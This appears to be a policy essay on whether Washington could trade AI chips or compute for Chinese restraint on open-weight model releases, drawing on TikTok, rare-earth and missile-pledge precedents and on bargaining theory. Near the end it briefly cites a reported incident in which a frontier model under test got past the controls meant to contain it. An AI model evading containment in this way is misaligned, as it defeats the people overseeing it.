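Chinese and American negotiators announced a framework deal on TikTok in Madrid in September 2025. A deputy head of China's internet regulator said the deal would include a licence to use the app's algorithm and that the government would review the technology export, China Daily reported. According to *China, US reach framework deal on TikTok* (Clarke, 2025), the trade negotiator Li Chenggang said the consensus also covered lower investment barriers and more economic cooperation. Li's description suggests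 that Beijing hoped for something in return, but neither phrase commits Washington to a particular step.

China and the United States approved the final TikTok deal in January 2026, according to Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026). A joint venture with a majority-American board now controls American users' data and content moderation. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of it, ByteDance owns 19.9%, and smaller investors own the rest, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data, while ByteDance's own companies keep the advertising and online shopping businesses.

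ByteDance also kept the rights to the algorithm and collects fees for its use, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the fees might reach half the venture's American profits. Trivium China (2026) concluded that ByteDance had given up little.

Beijing therefore won no clear concession from Washington, but it avoided most of the loss that Congress had intended. Adding an entry to its export-control catalogue had given it enough leverage to keep ByteDance in a business that American law required the company to leave. The 2024 law prohibited "any cooperation" between ByteDance and the new owners on operating a recommendation algorithm, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the licence is hard to reconcile with that ban. The new company may also depend on ByteDance for updates. Senator Markey warned in a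 letter published in May that ByteDance could disguise a malicious update as an urgent security fix (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### Rare earths and the H20

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things, and China dominates the supply. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring licences to export some of them. The same month, Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Negotiators met in Geneva in May and London in June, and China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. In July, Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20 again.

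American officials then described the H20 as part of the trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its return to the deal on rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a negotiating chip that the Americans had used in Geneva and London. But officials had said in June that the H20 was not up for negotiation, and China's Commerce Ministry said Washington had reversed the restriction on its own initiative. Neither government published a text that listed the H20 as given in exchange for magnets.

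The reversal probably helped the negotiations, but officials also had a reason to present an unpopular decision as a clever trade. The reversal created little goodwill. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

The exchange that autumn is much better documented. On 29 September the Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies in which blacklisted firms held at least half the shares. Ten days later China announced new controls that covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths. Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* describes those controls as retaliation. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

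Bessent said at the time that the American suspension was "in return for" the Chinese one, according to Kharon. The dates support this. The American suspension began on 10 November 2025, and China's ran until 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that the governments issued no joint text, although their separate accounts mostly agreed. The main uncertainty was the fate of the April rare-earth controls, which China's suspension did not clearly cover.

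Both governments had given up measures they had introduced only weeks before. American export control officials expected the pause to eliminate the need for only 245 licence applications, according to Transport Topics, though the rule would also have discouraged many sales for which nobody would have sought a licence. Such concessions are easy to make because each government only returns to its position from the summer, but they are also easy to reverse.

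The bargain lasted its full year, and in November 2026 both sides extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) covers the American side of the extension. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the Chinese measures, which include continued waivers for critical minerals and a pause on penalties against 27 American companies. The two governments had also proposed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of trade but had not finalised the plan.

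Both governments have kept creating new restrictions during the truce. In *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using such restrictions as leverage. A week later the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs among the threats to the truce. An agreement on open-weight models would need to cover substitute restrictions as well as the ones it named. Otherwise, Washington could license the promised H200s and tighten something else.

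### How the three cases compare

| | Missile pledges | TikTok | Rare-earth truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the exporter? | Mostly the Chinese state | Private owners, but the state had to approve the export | The state, through export licences |
| How clear was the promise? | Vague in 1991, clearer by 2000, with gaps on parts | Clear on ownership, less so on the algorithm | Clear on the October controls, unclear on the April ones |
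| Could anyone see a breach? | Intelligence agencies could, with years of argument | Ownership is public, but the algorithm is not | Buyers notice when shipments stop |
| Could the payer withdraw payment? | Yes, by refusing new satellite licences | Difficult, since the deal has closed | Yes, on both sides |
| How long did it last? | 17 months from the 1992 waiver to new sanctions, and 9 from the 2000 pledge | In force since January 2026 | One year, plus a two-month extension |

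State ownership did not guarantee compliance. All 11 bodies that Washington penalised in 1993 answered to China's State Council, headed by the premier. Either the government approved the shipments or it did not fully control its arms industry. In 2004 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency testified that Chinese suppliers to Pakistan and Iran had in some cases acted without the government's knowledge, which implies that the government knew in others. Small deals were especially easy to miss or excuse. In the mid-1990s a state company sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets for enriching uranium, reportedly for about $70,000, and Washington eventually decided against sanctions.

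China's main AI developers are private companies, but Beijing would find it harder to claim ignorance of what they release. Developers must now register before publishing certain models, and anyone can see a public release. A private transfer of weights would be much harder to verify, as with the crates at Sargodha, where the United States suspected a breach for years but could not prove it to its own satisfaction.

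Washington's ability to cut off satellite exports to China gave it limited leverage. It did so in 1991, 1993 and 2001, but the first two cutoffs also hurt American companies and ended after about nine and fourteen months, each in exchange for another Chinese promise. Chinese exporters could reasonably expect any punishment to be temporary. Nvidia would have at least as much reason to lobby for an early end to a ban on chip exports as the satellite maker Hughes had in its own case.

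### Why weights are different

The rare-earth deal gives both sides lasting leverage because a magnet factory needs new metal every month and will soon run short if China stops supplying it. Missile sales also allow some lasting leverage. By 1994 Pakistan had reportedly paid or agreed to pay $98 million for M-11s, launchers and equipment, or roughly $3 million per missile if it received about 30. A second country that wanted 30 would have had to place its own order, giving Washington another chance to prevent the sale.

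Pakistan needed Chinese blueprints, Chinese equipment and years of work before it could make missiles like the ones it had bought, whereas the first person to download an AI model can copy its weights without limit, at almost no cost, and supply everybody else. China could break a missile promise by selling a few parts to one customer and still have most of its restraint left to offer. But once a developer has published a model, China can only offer to withhold later ones.

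Like model weights, TikTok's algorithm can be copied, yet ByteDance kept control of it by licensing it to one known customer. Chinese developers could do the same with their strongest models, licensing the weights to selected companies and supplying updates. That would preserve some income and influence, though a leak from any customer would end the arrangement for that model.

Negotiations as slow as the missile talks would be a serious problem for AI. After Baker's press conference, the two governments took nine years to reach a fairly specific written promise. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in three months. If American officials needed even one year to decide whether a release had broken the rules, several newer models would already be out.

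China would not have to hold back any single model for decades, because models become outdated much faster than missiles. An M-11 missile from 1992 was still dangerous in 2002, but an attacker in 2026 would be unlikely to choose a model from 2024. Still, even the two-year delay in the earlier example would have to last longer than China's missile promises of 1992 and 2000 did.

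## Is there a price both sides could accept, and would the deal last?

A deal is possible if China would gain more from the compute than it would lose by holding models back, and the United States would gain more from that restraint than it would lose by supplying the compute. Both conditions could hold, but the amount of compute worth offering falls quickly once Washington accounts for restraint that would have happened anyway. Sustaining the deal would be harder than agreeing on the amount, because China could keep the chips and start publishing models again. Delivering the compute in small batches, each after a period of compliance, would probably reduce that risk most.

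### Joining two requests that would fail alone

If China stopped publishing flagship models in exchange for better American chips, both governments might prefer the result to no deal. Without an exchange, Beijing would lose users and goodwill by withholding its models, Washington would strengthen a rival by supplying chips, and neither would get anything in return.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines how adding or removing issues and parties changes a negotiation. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of terms that every side prefers to walking away. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side extract a one-sided gain. A deal on chips and models could therefore collapse if Beijing brought arms sales to Taiwan into the talks. Adding parties has similar effects. A deal that included chipmaking equipment would also need Dutch and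 Japanese consent, and both governments might want something in return.

The idea of bargaining with AI technology is older than the current argument over open models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) called it a "strategy of leverage", in which the United States uses AI exports to win political and technological concessions. The strategy's supporters included both people who wanted international AI safety standards and more traditional diplomats.

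### A worked example

The points in this example are invented and measure how much each government cares about an outcome. Suppose China loses 40 points by promising two years of restraint, and the United States gains 60. China gains 70 points from the compute on offer, and the United States loses 45, mostly in military and commercial advantage. Overall, China gains 30 points and the United States gains 15, so both should accept.

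Now suppose there is a 40% chance that China would have held the same models back without a deal. Washington then gets something new only 60% of the time, so its expected benefit falls from 60 to 36. That is less than the 45 it gives up, so it should refuse. China's expected loss also falls, to 24, for the same reason.

Both countries would gain again if the deal included half as much compute. This assumes that China's benefit from the compute and the United States' loss also halve, to 35 and 22.5.

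Finally, China might break the deal. If it takes the chips but still publishes in a quarter of the cases where it would have published without a deal, Washington's expected benefit falls to 27.

| Situation | US benefit | US cost | US gain | China's benefit | China's cost | China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 60 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 40% chance of restraint anyway | 36 | 45 | −9 | 70 | 24 | 46 |
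| Same chance, half the compute | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 | 35 | 24 | 11 |
| Half the compute, some risk of breach | 27 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 35 | 18 | 17 |

The United States still gains a little in the last row, and would keep gaining until the chance of breach reached 37.5%. But China gains more than it does with no breach, which is a bad sign for a deal that gives China all the compute at the start.

### How likely is restraint without a deal?

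Nobody knows the real figure, and the evidence is mixed. Mark MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2026, thought China was already moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. Alibaba has closed its flagship for commercial reasons. But the October export rules provide for nearly automatic licences for open releases, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Restraint is probably more likely for models that are very good at hacking than for ordinary flagships, and the hacking-capable models are the ones Washington would most want a deal to cover.

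Beijing also knows its own plans better than Washington does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identifies private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it, as one of the main reasons governments miss bargains that would suit them both. Chinese negotiators would have such a motive to insist that China was about to publish the weights of all its models.

The smaller offer, half the compute, is worth 35 to China. If Beijing has privately decided to keep publishing open-weight models, it would lose the full 40 by holding back, so it will refuse. If it has already privately decided to hold back, it loses nothing by agreeing, so it will accept. Washington would therefore give up compute only when China would have held back anyway, a problem that commentators on this trade seem to have missed.

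If Beijing intends to publish, an offer will change its behaviour only if it is worth more than 40 to China, which takes at least 58% of the original compute. Washington gains only if the offer stays below 80%. An offer of 60% meets both conditions. It is worth 42 to China, and the United States gives up 27 for an expected benefit of 36. But a one-in-four chance of breach would reduce the American gain to zero. Half the compute is a good offer only if Beijing hasn't yet decided, which is how Webster described its position in August.

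### Chips stay and promises end

Fearon's other main explanation for failed bargains is the commitment problem. Two governments may know each other's aims perfectly and both prefer a deal, but fail to reach one because one of them would later have reason to break it and nobody could force it to comply. This problem would be severe if the United States delivered all the chips at the start, because China could then publish the withheld models and keep the chips.

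The chips would also help China improve the models it withholds. A deal might therefore begin with China withholding a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro and end two years later with a much more dangerous one stored on a server in Beijing.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that DeepSeek made much of its progress through better use of memory and artificial training data, without the most advanced chips. If engineering can replace a lot of hardware, extra chips will strengthen Chinese models less, but Beijing will also offer less restraint on open-weight models in exchange for them.

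American chips would help China build better models, which could let it demand more in the next deal. Suppose the models China could publish in two years would do 60 units of harm to the United States without a deal, and 90 if China had American chips for those two years. Beijing could then ask for up to 30 units more, twice what Washington gained from the original offer.

Fearon describes the same problem with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns thought he would use the advantage to press for more. The refusal contributed to a war both countries wanted to avoid. In such cases, the weaker side may fear a later attack less than the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

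His model of preventive war shows why the size of a concession matters. One state's chance of winning a war is about to rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Its rival will attack now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is the rival's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the two states care about the future. Take δ = 0.9 and a starting chance of 50%. If the chance of winning rises to 55%, the left side is negative and the rival never attacks. If it rises to 60%, the rival attacks unless war would cost it at least 40% of everything at stake.

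Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems that Fearon describes. The same reasoning applies to chip sales, though refusing one is a much smaller matter than going to war. Washington has less to fear from selling 10,000 chips a week than from selling half a million at once.

### Threats to publish

Payment could also give China a reason to publish more models, or to say that it will. If the United States pays 27 to keep one dangerous model private, Beijing could let a developer announce another and ask for a second payment. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, but it might become interested in open weights if that brought it Nvidia chips. Nobody appears to have published this argument about open models, though people have long made it about ransoms.

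A threat to keep releasing models would be believable because China would only have to continue what it does now. The October rules give Beijing a way to stop releases, so it could also offer to stop them in exchange for compute. A threat would be hard to tell from an ordinary refusal to stop. Clearer signs of extortion would be a developer training a model specially for hacking shortly before talks, or a ministry suddenly approving a release it had blocked.

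Beijing has some reason to think pressure works. The closest evidence is Washington's decision in July 2025 to allow H20 sales to China again. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the reversal an implicit acknowledgement that China's coercive leverage works, through tools such as raw material licences and antitrust investigations. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, describes a more ordinary exchange, in which China eased rare earth exports and approved an American software company's acquisition. In both accounts, China got something by loosening controls it had imposed itself.

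The best protection would be to agree in advance on a threshold and an amount of compute, and to refuse to bargain over individual models. Beijing could then not trade restraint one release at a time, though it could still bring more dangerous models to the next negotiation.

### Designs that would make breach less tempting

Delivering the chips in small instalments would reduce both China's temptation to cheat and the number of chips lost if it did. In the earlier example, the United States would license 500,000 chips a year. If it delivered them quarterly and China broke the deal after the first delivery, China would have 125,000 chips instead of 500,000.

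The timing of the compute matters as much as the amount. The offer worth 42 to China could be split into eight quarterly installments worth 5.25 each. If China loses 5 a quarter through restraint, and each installment arrives only after a quarter without a forbidden release, Beijing always does slightly better by waiting for the next one. A real offer would need a margin larger than 0.25, because opposition from a single minister could easily outweigh a gain that small.

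In a footnote, Fearon adds that concessions over territory lead to war only if the land cannot be traded in small enough pieces. Chips are easy to trade in small batches, but a flagship model can't be divided because a developer either publishes the weights or doesn't. China could still do a lot of damage in one afternoon, however carefully the United States had rationed the chips.

A delay would limit that damage better than a permanent ban. If a developer finishes a new flagship model every three months and has to hold each one for six months, it never has more than about two in reserve. Under a permanent ban, it would have eight after two years, though the oldest would have lost much of their value.

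Repeated exchanges can also support cooperation, since each side can punish the other next time. Fearon warns that this fails when one betrayal is fatal, as between two gunslingers who might shoot each other in the back. One published model would not be fatal to the United States, so Washington could at least punish China by stopping the next shipment. China would have to believe that threat, though, and Washington's record with the missile pledges would not help.

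Short renewable terms would address the risk that China breaks the deal after the last delivery of compute, when it would have nothing more to lose. Six-month terms might work, because a developer could plan its launches and Washington could stop before it had delivered too much. But every renewal would be another chance to demand more. The 2025 trade truce already depends on extensions, and companies complain that they don't know what the rules will be in the spring.

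Rented compute would be easier to withdraw. McGuire made this point in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that stopping chip exports takes a few years to have its full effect, while an American cloud provider could shut off a Chinese company at once. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how anyone could cut off access without knowing which accounts were Chinese. McGuire conceded that this was complicated.

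A deal could largely avoid that difficulty by opening the service only to named companies, each with its own allowance. Washington could raise its November rule's limit for Moonshot or DeepSeek and renew the permission every quarter. But if Washington cut off access, a company would still have any model it had already trained on the chips and downloaded. Renting out chips only to run models for users would be safer, because that use ends when access does, but a provider might struggle to prevent customers from also training on them.

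Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its new strength if that reassures a rival. Renting chips instead of owning them would limit China in this way, but it would also mean accepting the dependence on American compute that Beijing has spent years trying to escape.

Washington could also cap China's total compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, and aiming for a fixed American advantage instead of the largest possible one. If American companies kept seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, roughly the current ratio, China could add 100,000 chips, including Huawei's, for every 700,000 that American companies installed. Washington could then better predict how much advantage it was giving up. But the offer would be less attractive to Beijing, which would be buying chips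 no better than Huawei's and agreeing to stay behind.

### Other things Washington could offer

The United States could offer less compute if American developers also held back their strongest open models. Chinese developers would then lose fewer users, and the restraint would protect the United States for longer. In the invented units, China's loss might fall from 40 to 30 while the American benefit rose from 60 to 70. An offer worth 31 would then be enough, instead of one worth more than 40.

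American companies would fight such a promise, and it would be hard to enforce. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open-weight AI, and that many other large technology companies support it. Just Security criticised a proposal to restrict American open-weight releases as another example of the administration's instinct for coercion.

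*Before parity*, an essay written before the May summit, suggests that in exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could instead let a negotiated list of important Chinese companies use Claude Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and cap the number of tokens. The essay also proposes a mutual rule that whoever builds a model well above the state of the art should give defenders time to catch up.

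This would address Beijing's fear of Mythos more directly than a shipment of chips would, and Washington could stop it at any time. It would hardly help China train better models. But a Chinese bank would have to let an American company search its code for weaknesses. MacCarthy and Schonander also quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. They say Amodei has already refused one Chinese think tank's request for access.

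### Mallaby's case for the trade

The strongest argument for giving China more compute comes from Mallaby, in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He worries less about an AI-assisted war between superpowers than about criminals, terrorists and rogue states getting powerful models. He would accept slightly looser American chip controls if they were necessary to get a joint agreement against the spread of these models.

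Mallaby draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies when they built the non-proliferation system, which let other countries have civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections and gave up the bomb. He thinks the United States and China could offer other countries AI on similar terms. Most countries depend on American chips, so an agreement between the United States and China could bind nearly every country. He would even give responsible governments their own switch for turning a model off.

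He also thinks a somewhat stronger China might be safer. The United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them, and mutual deterrence later prevented a superpower war. This is the weakest part of the argument, because nuclear deterrence rests on the certainty of retaliation, and governments often cannot tell who carried out a cyberattack. China can also already deter the United States with nuclear weapons.

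In June Mallaby imagined a crisis, about a year away, in which DeepSeek had a Mythos-level model and Washington had days to negotiate before the company released it. Two months later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability to build exploits. No such crisis followed, and the internet has survived so far, which suggests that he overstated the immediate danger. But the argument for restraint can still get stronger if each generation is more capable, and he is right that chip controls cannot recall a model once it is out.

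### Washington's case against

McGuire gives the best American reply. He agrees that strong open models are dangerous, but says the best ones are Chinese, so the first step is to constrain Chinese AI, and selling China compute would do the opposite. He also argues that no government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build, and that if restraint is in Beijing's interest, Washington should not have to offer compute in exchange.

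Waiting may benefit the United States as well. In the spring of 2026, McGuire estimated that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. He said that, under Huawei's own plans, Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times better than Huawei's to 17 times better within two years. If he is right, China will increasingly want foreign compute, and Washington could wait for better terms or never sell.

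McGuire doubts that China would keep its word, and recalls that it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after other countries agreed on it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he therefore recommends a narrow dialogue on safety and maximum pressure through export controls. Amodei's position is similar. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, he would leave lower-risk open models alone, require stronger tests for dangerous ones and tighten chip controls.

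The argument is very strong for biological weapons but weaker for hacking, since Beijing keeps allowing the release of models with serious cyberattack capabilities. Four years of pressure have not stopped those releases.

### Beijing's case against

No Chinese official or scholar appears to have rejected this exact trade in public, so Beijing's objections have to be inferred from Chinese interests and earlier statements. The strongest objection is that China would give up protection against American chip controls in return for American chips. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a hedge against those controls and a way to widen the market for Chinese processors. If Washington later stopped the shipments, China would have fewer foreign users of its models and weaker chipmakers than before the deal.

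The brief ban on the H20 gives Beijing good reason to worry about that, so the commitment problem applies to both sides. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the Biden-era export controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China should not rely on any other power in sectors critical to national security.

Chinese leaders may also suspect a trap. McGuire says they see arms control as a way the United States made the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. That is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, but it fits MacCarthy and Schonander's warning about how Beijing would take such a request.

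Open models also bring China allies inside the United States. The Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 American start-ups, wrote a letter opposing limits on Chinese models. People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) celebrates the letter as a vote of confidence in Chinese open-source AI. The start-ups mostly want cheap models, and would have less reason to lobby for China if the supply stopped.

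This case is strongest against an exchange for H200s or rented chips, which leave China dependent. It is much weaker against an exchange for memory or chipmaking equipment, which would help China become independent, but those concessions would also be the hardest for Washington to take back.

### Shared safety standards without chips

Sheehan, Loke, Casper and MacCarthy all favour working on safety without offering compute in return. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act for its own reasons, and the two would share some information about emerging threats and how to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Governments would handle official exchanges, and researchers outside government could discuss less sensitive matters.

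Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, add a motive that both countries share. A disaster involving an open model could turn the public against all open models, much as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power, so developers and officials who want open models to survive should want to prevent such a disaster.

McGuire cites a Cold War precedent. The United States developed locks that prevented anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, and quietly cooperated with Moscow on the technology. Neither government wanted a thief or a rogue officer to set off a bomb, so neither had to offer the other a concession.

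The standards could also cover closed models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* supports Anthropic's call for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It cites OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which exposed flaws in the controls meant to contain a frontier model during testing. Beijing would more readily accept common tests if they also applied to American companies' best products. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, which The Straits Times reported in November, is a small official step in this direction.

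In the units of the earlier example, suppose China loses 5 from a rule on biological data and gains 10 from protecting its own people. China should adopt the rule even if it gets nothing in return, and will have no reason to abandon it when a trade truce ends. The United States would not have to supply chips, so it would not strengthen Chinese models or reward threats.

With technical discussion alone, each government would adopt only the standards it already wanted. For example, if China lost 40 units of value by withholding a model with strong hacking skills and gained only 10 in protection, more discussion would not by itself close that gap.
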